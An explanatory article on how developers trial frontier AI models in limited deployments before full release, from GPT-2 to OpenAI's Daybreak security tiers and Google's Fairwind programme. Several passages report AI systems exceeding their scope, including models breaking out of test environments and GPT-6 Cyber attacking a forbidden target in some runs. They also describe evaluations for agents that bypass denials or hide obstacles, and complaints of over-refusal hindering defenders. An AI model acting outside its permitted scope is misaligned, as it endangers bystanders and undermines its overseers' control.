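# External iteration: trying frontier AI models in limited deployments before full release

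## What a limited deployment is and why developers use one

In a limited deployment, people outside the organisation that built an artificial intelligence model use it under restrictions before its full release. The developer may restrict who uses the model, which functions they get, where they use it or for how long. Full release, also called general availability, begins when any customer who accepts the ordinary terms can use the model. The models are mostly frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. They write text and software and can work through long tasks on a computer.

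Developers usually run two other kinds of trial before a limited deployment. In internal testing, the developer or its contractors run evaluations and try to make the model fail. In internal deployment, the developer's staff use the unreleased model for real work. A limited deployment adds users who have their own purposes and do not answer to the developer.

"External iteration" means repeating limited deployments and changing the model between them, though it is not an established term. OpenAI uses "iterative deployment" to mean releasing successive systems and learning from each. In a staged release, each step gives more people access or offers a stronger version. A research preview is an early version that a developer offers to some users with a warning that it is unfinished. A trusted-access programme gives vetted users capabilities that the public does not get.

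### The cycle

The developer first restricts access to a group small enough to watch. It then monitors use through records, automated monitoring and users' own reports. If something goes wrong or differs from what the developer expected, it changes the model or its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that prevent or limit harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking accounts. The developer then reaches a gate, a decision point at which it widens access, keeps it the same or withdraws it. If it widens access, the cycle starts again with more people.

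OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a current example of these steps. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced that the model had reached the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that full access to these capabilities went to a small group of "alpha testers", including the US government and companies in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI declined to name the companies. It planned to monitor how the model performed in that group and to expand access once it was confident that Astra could help defenders with less potential for misuse.

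OpenAI tied the rest of the release to a short wait instead of a condition. Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that a limited set of organisations got Astra first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it "in the coming days". A few days may be enough to catch a gross malfunction, but they leave little time for research. Irene Solaiman, then at the AI company Hugging Face, surveyed five years of releases in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) and wrote that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks, months and sometimes years.

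### Learning and giving others time

Developers give two reasons for going slowly, and they tend to give them together. In its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote that it had adopted iterative deployment to better understand safety and misuse and to "give society time to adapt to changes". It added a third aim, getting the benefits to people, but that is a reason to release a model and has little to do with limiting the release. OpenAI explained the need for time to adapt at more length in an earlier post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, arguing that a gradual transition lets people and institutions experience the technology, adjust the economy and put regulation in place.

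A limited deployment can teach a developer about its model without giving others time to prepare, or the reverse. A developer that gives a model to fifty testers under confidentiality agreements may learn a great deal, but nobody else gets any warning. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI started with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, an approach Anthropic had taken earlier in the year with its Mythos model and Project Glasswing. If the businesses fix their systems in time, the release has served that purpose even if OpenAI learns nothing about Astra.

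The two aims call for different users and different lengths of deployment. A developer who wants to find out how a model behaves needs ordinary people, including careless ones and some who mean harm, and has to wait until they have used it enough to show this. A developer who wants to give others a head start needs the people who maintain the systems everyone else depends on, and has to wait until they have finished the important repairs.

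In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) treat the head start as the more neglected of the two. They define adaptation as reducing the harm that follows from a capability once it has spread, rather than changing the capability or slowing its spread. For instance, a company can adapt to AI-written phishing emails by training its staff to recognise them and reducing the number of people who hold sensitive files. They recommend staged release because it gives people time for such measures, and separately note that it allows monitoring of use while release is still limited. The extra time helps only if somebody outside the developer knows what is coming and has the means to act on it.

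### GPT-2, 2019

The practice got its name with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 generated English text one word at a time, and its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would withhold this version because people might use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, and would publish a much smaller one instead. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. In a May update, OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" and said the approach would give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications for society and evaluate the effects of each stage before the next.

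OpenAI published four sizes of the model over nine months. In its first posts, it listed the three smaller ones at 117, 345 and 762 million parameters; the table shows the later figures.

| 2019 | Version published | What accompanied it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | The decision to withhold the largest version |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes; larger versions for research partners only |
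| August | 774 million | A technical report and a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output |

This staged release differed somewhat from what developers do now. OpenAI limited the strength of the model available at each stage but let anyone download it, whereas with Astra it limited who had access. Only the arrangement with research partners, who had the largest version months before the public, was a limited deployment in the present sense.

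Of the four partners, Cornell University studied how susceptible people are to machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied what extremists could do with the model. The University of Oregon worked on measuring the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still recognise the model's text after someone had fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on their own material.

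The Cornell work had the most direct influence on the release. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's news articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked the samples, as a disinformation operation would, so the figure reflects the work of both the model and a human editor. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. By November Cornell had compared the model sizes on a credibility scale of 0 to 10. OpenAI reported scores of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest, and said the small gain of 0.19 points between the last two made it more inclined to publish the largest.

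That is a reasonable inference about the last step, but the bigger step, of 0.65 points, was already public by then. If a developer compares each stage only with the one before, it can go from no release to full release in steps that all look small, without ever deciding whether to accept the total change.

Efforts to detect the model's output went worse. OpenAI estimated in August that a working detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, and that existing methods reached the low to middle nineties. The standard is strict because people write most of the text a detector would check. If a detector errs equally often on human and machine text, then in a million posts written by people it would wrongly flag 50,000 at 95% accuracy, 1,000 at 99.9% and 100 at 99.99%. In November OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output. OpenAI judged this too low for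 a detector to be used alone and recommended combining it with human judgement and information about a text's origin, but still published the model.

OpenAI did not know how people used the published versions, because they ran the model on their own machines and left no record with the company. It found no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of spam and phishing, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of all threats. The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was feasible by fine-tuning GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, but OpenAI had no good way to find out whether anyone outside a university had done the same. In May, it had listed "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses" among the things it weighed.

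Other groups' progress also limited how long the delay could matter. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November other organisations had released larger models. OpenAI still completed the staged release to give the field a full example of one. According to MIT Technology Review's summary, OpenAI concluded in its report on the process that both the stages and the partnerships were worth repeating. But OpenAI was judging its own experiment, and nobody tested its conclusion against a release of the full model in February.

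### What a developer can take back

Each stage of GPT-2's release was final, because anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, also called its parameters, can run the model, alter it and pass it on. With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's computers, and users send requests over the internet and receive answers. The developer can record those requests, limit their number and, as Solaiman points out, revoke a user's access. It can also roll back the model, which means withdrawing a version and returning to an earlier one.

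Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from written descriptions, shows how quickly the difference can matter. The company Stability AI meant to release it in stages in the summer of 2022. In Solaiman's account, the company first offered a hosted model and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* describes a less contained first stage, in which more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day and approved researchers could download the weights.

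The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, dated 17 August 2022, records that users of the message board 4chan were generating pornographic images of celebrities with Stable Diffusion, which had reportedly leaked there. Stability AI officially released the model on 22 August (Willison, 2022, *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*). The company's chief executive called the leak "unfortunate" and pointed to a filter in the software that blocks offensive images, but users could switch it off, as Mind Matters (2022) noted. On a hosted service, the filter runs on the company's machines, so users can't switch it off.

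The leak itself probably did little harm beyond what the official release would have allowed a few days later, since Stability AI had intended to publish the weights all along. But it undermined the staged release, because the company could no longer apply anything it learned from its testers in those last days to the copies already in circulation.

Meta had a similar experience in 2023 with its language model LLaMA, which it offered to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. The weights appeared on 4chan within about a week. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users promptly posted copies on public sites, Meta filed takedown requests, and one programmer got a version running on a laptop. Vetting who can download a model therefore limits its spread only as long as everyone approved keeps the file private.

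Developers can technically withdraw a hosted model after release. Fortune reported that in June 2026 Anthropic disputed a US government order concerning its models but complied and took them offline. A company could not have complied effectively if its customers had held the weights. Even for a hosted model, withdrawal only stops future use. If someone has already used the model to find a vulnerability in a bank's software, the vulnerability and the knowledge of it remain.

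### The argument and its premises

The case for limited deployment, as developers make it, comes to something like this:

Premise 1: Some effects of a model appear only when people use it.

Premise 2: Those effects cost less to correct while few people have the model.

Premise 3: The developer will act on what it learns.

Conclusion: A developer should give a new model to a few people first, and widen access as it learns.

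Good evidence supports the claim that some effects appear only in use. A frontier model has no fixed list of applications, so testers can only test the ones they think of. Roughly two years after it opened its models to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI wrote that it had gained insights into use and abuse that it could not have had without real-world deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives a more specific case. During limited use of a model built for long tasks, OpenAI observed failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. The users were OpenAI's own staff, so giving the model real work was enough to reveal these failures without outsiders. Developers can also catch some problems earlier by replaying past conversations with an unreleased model, a method called deployment simulation. Outsiders are still needed,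 but only to reveal effects that depend on aims, skills and surroundings that the developer's staff do not share.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made an earlier version of the claim about cost in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), where he described a dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but cannot yet foresee which changes it will need. By the time the harmful effects are clear, the technology is so entwined with the economy and daily life that changing it is expensive and slow. A limited deployment is an attempt to learn about some of these effects while the technology is still easy to change.

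A limited deployment only partly resolves Collingridge's dilemma. A trial with a few thousand users can expose a faulty filter or a model that deletes files. The dilemma remains for effects that appear only with a hundred million users, such as those on employment or elections. The approach also assumes that the developer keeps control while it learns, which is false if the first stage is publishing the model's weights.

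Developers have a mixed record of acting on what they learn, and this is the weakest point of limited deployment. By OpenAI's account, the process worked as intended with the model for long tasks. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, gave users more control and then restored limited access. GPT-2 is a less encouraging example. In August 2019, OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest version within months unless a partner's findings or malicious use changed its mind. It went ahead with the release even though the detection results fell far short of the standard it had described.

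In its 2025 post, OpenAI presented its withholding of GPT-2 as an example of caution out of proportion to the system's apparent power. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who helped write the May 2019 GPT-2 update and later led policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that the post pushed OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. If he is right, a limited deployment is unlikely to stop a release, because small trials seldom produce evidence that strong.

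Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, makes a related case for releasing risk-management practices, rather than models, early and iterating on them. He starts from a dilemma that resembles Collingridge's. Rules written now may be ill-conceived because nobody understands the risks well, but waiting for that understanding could take decades, during which society tolerates the risks. As a partial answer, he proposes that AI companies treat their safety policies as they treat their products, by releasing a rough version, noticing what fails and revising it. These policies would contain "if-then commitments", in which a company names a dangerous capability and says what protections it will need if a model acquires it. He suggests that critics should complain less about the policies' lack of rigour and more about how rarely companies revise them.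 Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic, which publishes such commitments.

This reasoning applies poorly to the models themselves. A company can fully replace a poor policy with a better one, but the exploits and images that people made with a poorly protected model remain after the model is replaced. Karnofsky himself observes that it may be impossible to get solid answers about risks such as help with biological weapons until systems that clearly pose the danger exist, and by then the risk may be significant. Learning from experience works poorly when the first bad experience is a catastrophe. His argument does bear on the third premise, however, because a developer is more likely to act on a finding if it wrote down beforehand what it would do, and outsiders can then check whether it did.

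### Do small steps make staging unnecessary?

One objection to staged release comes from people who want developers to be more careful. They argue that most new models are only slightly more capable than models already on the market. If millions of people have used the older model without a disaster, a slightly better one probably won't cause one either, so staging its release would do little to reduce risk. They add that a developer has already achieved what staging is meant to achieve if it tests thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, leaves a margin for error, makes its safeguards hard to break and monitors use. On this view, staged release is a substitute for these practices, and developers should put their effort into the practices instead.

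OpenAI draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same premise. It argued in a 2025 post that because progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. The two positions are compatible because iterating across models is different from staging the release of a single model. When each model is a small step beyond the last, the full release of one serves as the trial of the next, and a separate limited deployment adds little. Lessons from the last model no longer transfer after a large step, so the developer has to learn from the new model while few people have it.

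The objection depended on two conditions, and by 2026 neither held for the strongest models. The first was that models were still some way from dangerous capabilities, since staging would matter more once even a modest advance could enable catastrophic misuse. Astra is the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Reaching that level doesn't prove that Astra was a large advance over earlier models, but near such a threshold even small advances can be dangerous. The second condition was thorough testing and sound safeguards, but in July 2026 OpenAI reported that its evaluations had missed failures that its employees then encountered.

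The objection is still a good one for routine chatbot updates, where staging every minor version mostly adds paperwork. It also contains the useful suggestion that developers can limit which functions are available as well as who has access. A developer can give many people a new model early but withhold fine-tuning, which can strip out refusals, and the most powerful scaffolding (the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and pursue a task over many steps).

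## How access is limited and who chooses the first users

A developer can limit the number and kind of users, the features they can use, the version of the model, the permitted uses, the location, the rate of use and the length of the trial. These limits all prevent harm by preventing some kinds of use, but the developer then learns little about those uses.

### What each limit prevents and what it costs

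Limiting the number of users reduces the opportunities for harm and lets the developer's staff look closely at each problem. However, rare failures may never occur in a small group. Developers tend to count organisations rather than people, which makes their figures hard to compare. OpenAI began a preview of its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026 with roughly 20 customers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reported more than 650 partners in Google's Fairwind Program, which offers security teams early access to its models. A partner can be a government agency or a telephone company, so neither figure measures how many people used the models.

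Limiting access to certain kinds of user mainly reduces deliberate misuse. Google checks applicants' security history and record of ethical conduct, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page. OpenAI verifies identities and asks for legal attestations. Attackers can still steal approved accounts, so since September 2026 OpenAI has required individual users of its security programme to log in with a physical security key.

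A trial with a vetted security firm shows the developer little about how careless or malicious users would behave. The firm's staff can recognise a dangerous command, and they have a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. If the filters stop no attacks during the trial, there may have been none to stop. A developer can partly fill this gap with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail, but people hired to attack a model may try different things from people who want the output that the safeguards block.

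Restricting a model's functions, for example by letting it reply in text but not run commands or send email, reduces the damage a mistake can do. But the developer won't see failures that involve the missing functions, and it loses the users who would have come for them. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a preview available only through Codex, the company's coding tool, and its API, which lets other software send requests to a model. It was not yet available in ChatGPT. The preview could therefore show how the models handled software projects, but little about how they would answer a teenager with homework or someone worried about a medicine.

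Early users may also get a different version of the model from the one the public will get. GPT-2's staged release began with smaller versions, which were less useful to a propagandist but also a poorer guide to what the largest could do. Trusted-access programmes give a small group a model with fewer safeguards than the public one, so those users' experience is weak evidence of how well the public version's filters work. And if the developer keeps changing the model during a trial, the final version may contain changes that no outsider has tried.

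A developer can forbid a use in a contract or block it in software. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that people who protect critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model made for them, to hunt for bugs and study malware, but OpenAI still blocked them from using it to steal credentials or write malware. Google allows its Fairwind partners to simulate attacks and take malware apart only for defensive or academic purposes. A developer learns more from software blocks than from contracts, because it can count the refused requests and check whether they were legitimate, while a user who breaks a contract has every reason to hide it.

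Access can be limited to a country, a company's network or a sealed-off test system. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's security model of November 2026, must by default come from approved networks, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. This makes a stolen login harder to use from elsewhere. OpenAI also advises security teams to run its models in isolated environments, away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. Isolation protects bystanders if a model attacks the wrong target, but the model may behave differently in a real company's network, which has forgotten servers and muddled permissions that the isolated environment lacks. A trial in one country likewise reveals little about use under other laws and in other languages.

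Rate limits slow down attackers who need many attempts. They also hinder anyone trying to distil the model, which means training another model on its answers. However, they may lead the developer to underestimate what the model can do with a larger budget. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6-Cyber, another of its security models, the budget affected how it compared with the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, where a model has to turn a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, Sol did better when each model had 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600.

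Price also limits use. Fernholz reports in TechCrunch (*OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, November 2026) that an engineer, Max Justicz, spent about $5,000 on subscriptions and usage to find several exploits. OpenAI spent $1.2 million on its own search for vulnerabilities in Linux. A trial among people with hobbyist budgets can't show what a government could do with the same model.

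A short trial limits exposure only if access ends when the trial does. Most trials end in wider access, so shortening one usually gives more people the model sooner. The developer also loses the chance to see problems that develop slowly, such as users who stop checking the model's work after a month, or an attacker who probes the filters a little every day.

Developers rarely tighten all the limits at once. A company that vets its users strictly can relax the model's safeguards, and so learns more about what the model can do. A company that admits anybody has to keep the safeguards tight, and learns more about how well they work.

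### Four ways of combining the limits

| Deployment | First users | Who chose them | Restricted period |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Test Kitchen, 2022 | People in the US who registered | Google | No fixed end |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early 2026 | A small group of business customers | Anthropic | Days |
| GPT-5.6, June 2026 | About 20 partners | OpenAI and the US government | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November 2026 | Some vetted security teams | OpenAI | No fixed end |

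AI Test Kitchen was a phone app in which Google let members of the public try LaMDA, its conversational language model. Google limited what the app could do far more than who could use it. The app offered three demonstrations instead of an open chat. In one, LaMDA described a place the user named. In another, it broke a goal into smaller tasks. In the third, it talked only about dogs, even if the user tried to change the subject. Users could mark a reply as offensive, untrue or off topic.

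This design suited Google, which was worried about what LaMDA might say. Google could learn whether LaMDA stayed on the subject of dogs, but not how people would have used it given a free choice. A few months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview where people could type any request, and they found their own uses for it.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic limited who could use it but largely let those users choose what to do with it. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four companies spent the days before the release testing the model on their own work. Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, ran it through a legal benchmark, where it scored 90.2%, and had experienced lawyers try it. Developers at bolt.new, a service for building apps, avoided sharing their first impressions so they wouldn't bias one another. For one of them, Opus 4.6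 found the cause of a faulty chart on its first attempt, after the previous model had failed to fix the chart in more than five.

The customers ran these tests to see whether the model suited their products and whether they could offer it to their own users on launch day. None of the tests that Anthropic describes involved an attempt at misuse. Anthropic says that customers' feedback directly shapes the version it releases, but it gives no example of a change that a customer prompted. An engineer at Shopify said that this was one of the first early-access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give. That is a good sign, but a few days of testing by enthusiasts is weak evidence that nothing was wrong with the model.

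OpenAI said the GPT-5.6 preview was partly meant to find out whether legitimate users could still get their work done under the models' safeguards, which it expected to interrupt some of that work. It had trained the models to refuse prohibited requests and added classifiers, programs that check a reply for signs of misuse while the model is writing it. In higher-risk cases, the system could pause the reply while a larger model reviewed the conversation.

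Trusted partners can help a developer estimate how often its filters block legitimate work. If nearly all of them are honest, nearly every block they meet is a mistake, so the developer doesn't have to work out who is lying. The same partners are useless for estimating how many attacks the filters miss. OpenAI relied on outside experts and automated red teaming for that. The automated red teaming used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours of computing on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. Even the estimate of mistaken blocks holds only for the sort of work the 20 partners did. A biology student on ChatGPT may set off the filters far more often than a software company does.

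OpenAI made the models generally available on 9 July. It had judged that Sol, the strongest of them, did not reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack on its own.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI has expanded its security programme by adding tiers. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, which let individuals verify their identity automatically so that they would face fewer obstacles in security work. It later added higher tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as defenders, with a specially trained model called GPT-5.4-Cyber. By August its Daybreak programme had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that screen the public's security requests. Daybreak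 Red gives them models trained for security work, including exploit development.

The difference between the tiers is large. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits together or getting around a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
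| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters in Daybreak Blue made almost no difference to these requests, because OpenAI had also trained Sol to refuse them. OpenAI wrote the test and chose the kind of requests that the Red models are meant to answer, so the figures are of little use for judging everyday defensive work such as reviewing code, for which it recommends Blue.

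On 5 November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for security research. OpenAI rates it Critical, one level above the High rating it gave GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI staged the release even within its restricted tier, Daybreak Red, starting with selected customers that included security teams at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. NDTV reported that OpenAI would extend access to all approved Red customers over the following weeks, and that it opened the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to all of them on the day it introduced the new model.

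The programme has given defenders at least part of the head start OpenAI wants, though OpenAI's own researchers did the work, not the programme's outside users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reported that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had classified all 81 as high severity and had released fixes for many of them. OpenAI also reported working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. It had sent 304 critical findings to the maintainers with proposed fixes.

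Vetting users also does not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misuse and from misalignment, in which the model pursues something other than what its users intend. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, linked the new model's training to AI systems breaking out of their test environments over the summer. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement presents the model as staying within the scope researchers set.

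OpenAI tested this by placing a forbidden target within the model's reach. Without special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. That is a big improvement if it carries over to real networks, but the result comes from the developer's own test. Even an honest customer can still do damage with a model that occasionally attacks the wrong machine.

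### Gemini 4 Argon since September 2026

When Google announced its general model Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, it gave access first to selected cybersecurity partners from Fairwind, a vetted security programme, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google said paying API customers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access next, but gave no date for a public release. OpenAI similarly gave Daybreak organisations the first access to Astra.

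The restricted period lasted about two weeks. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that Google kept testing the model during that time, then opened it to developers and businesses worldwide and to subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan. That plan cost $20 a month in the United States, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. Free users still had no access. This remaining restriction has more to do with revenue and computing capacity than with safety, since an attacker could easily pay $20 a month.

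Google restricted access to Argon's security version separately from the general model. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reported that Google planned to admit hundreds of new partners to Fairwind, which gives vetted defenders a version of Argon with specialised security capabilities. In late November, Google still reserved its security models for a set of Fairwind partners. Access to the general model had expanded from vetted partners to any paying customer in a fortnight, while the security version, which would be most useful to an attacker, still required background checks.

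Most of what Google publicised at the wider release concerned productivity. It said, for instance, that Argon had helped increase the code its staff submitted with AI agents by more than 35%, and had cut by almost a third the number of changes they had to undo. Google could have gathered those figures without outside partners, since they come from inside the company.

### Developers and governments as selectors

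A developer that chooses its own first users can pick those suited to what it wants to learn, but it can also favour good customers or people likely to praise the model. Early access is valuable, particularly in security, where a company with a stronger model can sell a better service than its competitors. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that OpenAI allows firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike to build its models into their security products and use them in work for clients. Google forbids its Fairwind partners to share or resell access. OpenAI's approach benefits more organisations, including small ones that would never apply, but it also gives the first firms control over the others' access.

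Google has at least published its priorities. Flynn listed governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software, saying that society depends on them most. Choosing these groups makes sense for giving defenders a head start, but they are a poor sample of ordinary users.

The US government became involved in the choice in the summer of 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies examine the most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. Participation is voluntary, and the government was still working out the framework when OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

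Examining a model and choosing its customers are separate powers, and Quartz noted that the restricted rollout went beyond the order's voluntary review. Accounts differ on the extent of the government's role. OpenAI wrote that it was starting with a small group at the government's request and had "shared" the participants with the government. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported that the government had approved each name. Approval would give the government a veto over who may buy a product, while merely informing officials would leave the choice to OpenAI. OpenAI did not name the partners, so outsiders could not judge whether they were chosen for what they could teach, what they protected or their connections.

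OpenAI complied but objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default". It argued that government control of access keeps the best tools from users and businesses, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in this argument. But it restricts access to its security models on its own initiative, so its complaint is about who decides and by what rules, rather than restriction itself, and it has a good case. A developer that faces an unfinished framework can't know in advance what evidence will end the restriction, and "voluntary" probably meant less than usual because Anthropic had taken two models offline that month to comply with a government directive. Still, the delay was only thirteen days, well within the 30 that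 the order allows for review, and the government may know about threats that a company does not.

A 2021 proposal called for a neutral staged release board, so that a developer would not be the only judge of its own release. The board could publish its criteria and require a developer to include users it would be unlikely to pick, such as its critics or small organisations with poor security. It could also ask beforehand what a trial was meant to find out. The board would need confidential information about the model, enough expertise to question the developer and the ability to decide within days. It would also need some power over the release, because a developer under commercial pressure could otherwise ignore its advice. Deciding who would appoint and pay its members is harder, since money from developers or appointments by the government would bring back the interests the board is meant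 to exclude. In 2026, developers still chose the first users of their models, though the government was involved in the case of GPT-5.6.

### Do defenders get weakened models?

Some security researchers complain that the safeguards hinder defenders rather than attackers. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. Justicz, the engineer who spent $5,000 on his searches, told TechCrunch in November that OpenAI appeared to have recently "nerfed" Daybreak Blue, making it less useful for finding vulnerabilities. Other professionals argue that attackers can remove the safeguards from a model with published weights, while defenders have to accept a hosted model's refusals.

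OpenAI does not respond directly to Justicz's claim in Fernholz's article. It answers the broader complaint by offering more permissive models to people who accept more vetting. It said in August that it had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber partly because the previous model had persistently refused researchers' requests, and the rise from 57.3% to 95.0% suggests that the new model fixed much of the problem for Red users. OpenAI defends the remaining blocks by saying that attack and defence can look alike at first, as they do when someone asks a model to break into a server they may or may not own.

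This answer helps people in Daybreak Blue less. They complete almost none of the advanced requests on OpenAI's own test, and they need further approval to move up. But the weaker tier is still useful. Using GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue, Justicz found a severe vulnerability that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. He had the model search code where he had once found a bug himself, and it found the new one in two hours.

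Justicz also said he had joined the programme by uploading a photo of his driving licence. A criminal could do the same, perhaps with somebody else's licence, so it would be reckless to offer the Red models on those terms. OpenAI can give Blue users a stronger model if it checks them more thoroughly, but thorough checks take time and tend to exclude the independent researchers and volunteer maintainers it says it wants to reach. OpenAI counts its participants only in the "thousands".

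The value of restricting access depends on what other models attackers can use. The restrictions mostly burden defenders if models with published weights are nearly as good at finding vulnerabilities as the restricted model, but they delay attackers too if those models are much worse.

It is easier to settle whether OpenAI weakened Daybreak Blue. One user's impression could reflect a change to the model, a change to the filters or a run of harder problems. OpenAI could run the same set of requests every month and publish the completion rates along with any changes to the safeguards. This would benefit OpenAI, because participants who don't know that the safeguards have changed will report the result as a fault in the model.

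## How a limited deployment differs from internal testing

A limited deployment exposes outsiders to a model the developer does not yet fully understand, so it is worth running only if it reveals something safer methods miss. The four main alternatives are to run evaluations and red teaming, invite outside evaluators, replay old conversations with the new model, or let the developer's staff use it. Developers usually combine them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists model evaluations, consultation with experts, experience with other deployed models and monitoring after release among the evidence the company uses to assess risk.

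The table compares the alternatives with a limited deployment. "Inputs" are the requests, files and web pages that the model has to deal with.

| Source of evidence | Who supplies the inputs | Real consequences? | Detects well | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations and red teaming | Testers | Not if the isolation holds | Rare, severe behaviour that testers look for | Unforeseen uses; how often a failure occurs |
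| Outside evaluators | Independent specialists | Not if the isolation holds | The developer's blind spots | Ordinary users; whatever the agreement excludes |
| Deployment simulation | Past users of an older model | No | Common failures and their frequency | Rare failures; users' reactions |
| Internal deployment | The developer's staff | Yes | Failures in long, real tasks | People unlike the staff |
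| Limited deployment | Outside users | Yes | Failures that depend on users' aims, skills and surroundings | Rare failures; effects that need many users |

### Evaluations and red teaming

In an evaluation, a model works through a fixed set of tasks, and a person or a program scores the results. Developers often write a new evaluation after a failure so they can check whether later models repeat it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes such tests for the company's GPT-6.2 models. The tests check, among other things, whether AI agents (models that carry out a task through a series of actions) bypass explicit denials, hide obstacles from the user, expose sensitive data or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

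Evaluations suit behaviour that is too rare or too dangerous to wait for in real use. A developer can't responsibly find out whether its model helps with biological weapons by watching its customers, but it can ask the model the relevant questions as often as it likes. The developer learns little this way about how often the behaviour would occur in real use. If a model complies with 5% of a tester's hardest requests, the harm depends on how many such requests real users send, which the tester doesn't know.

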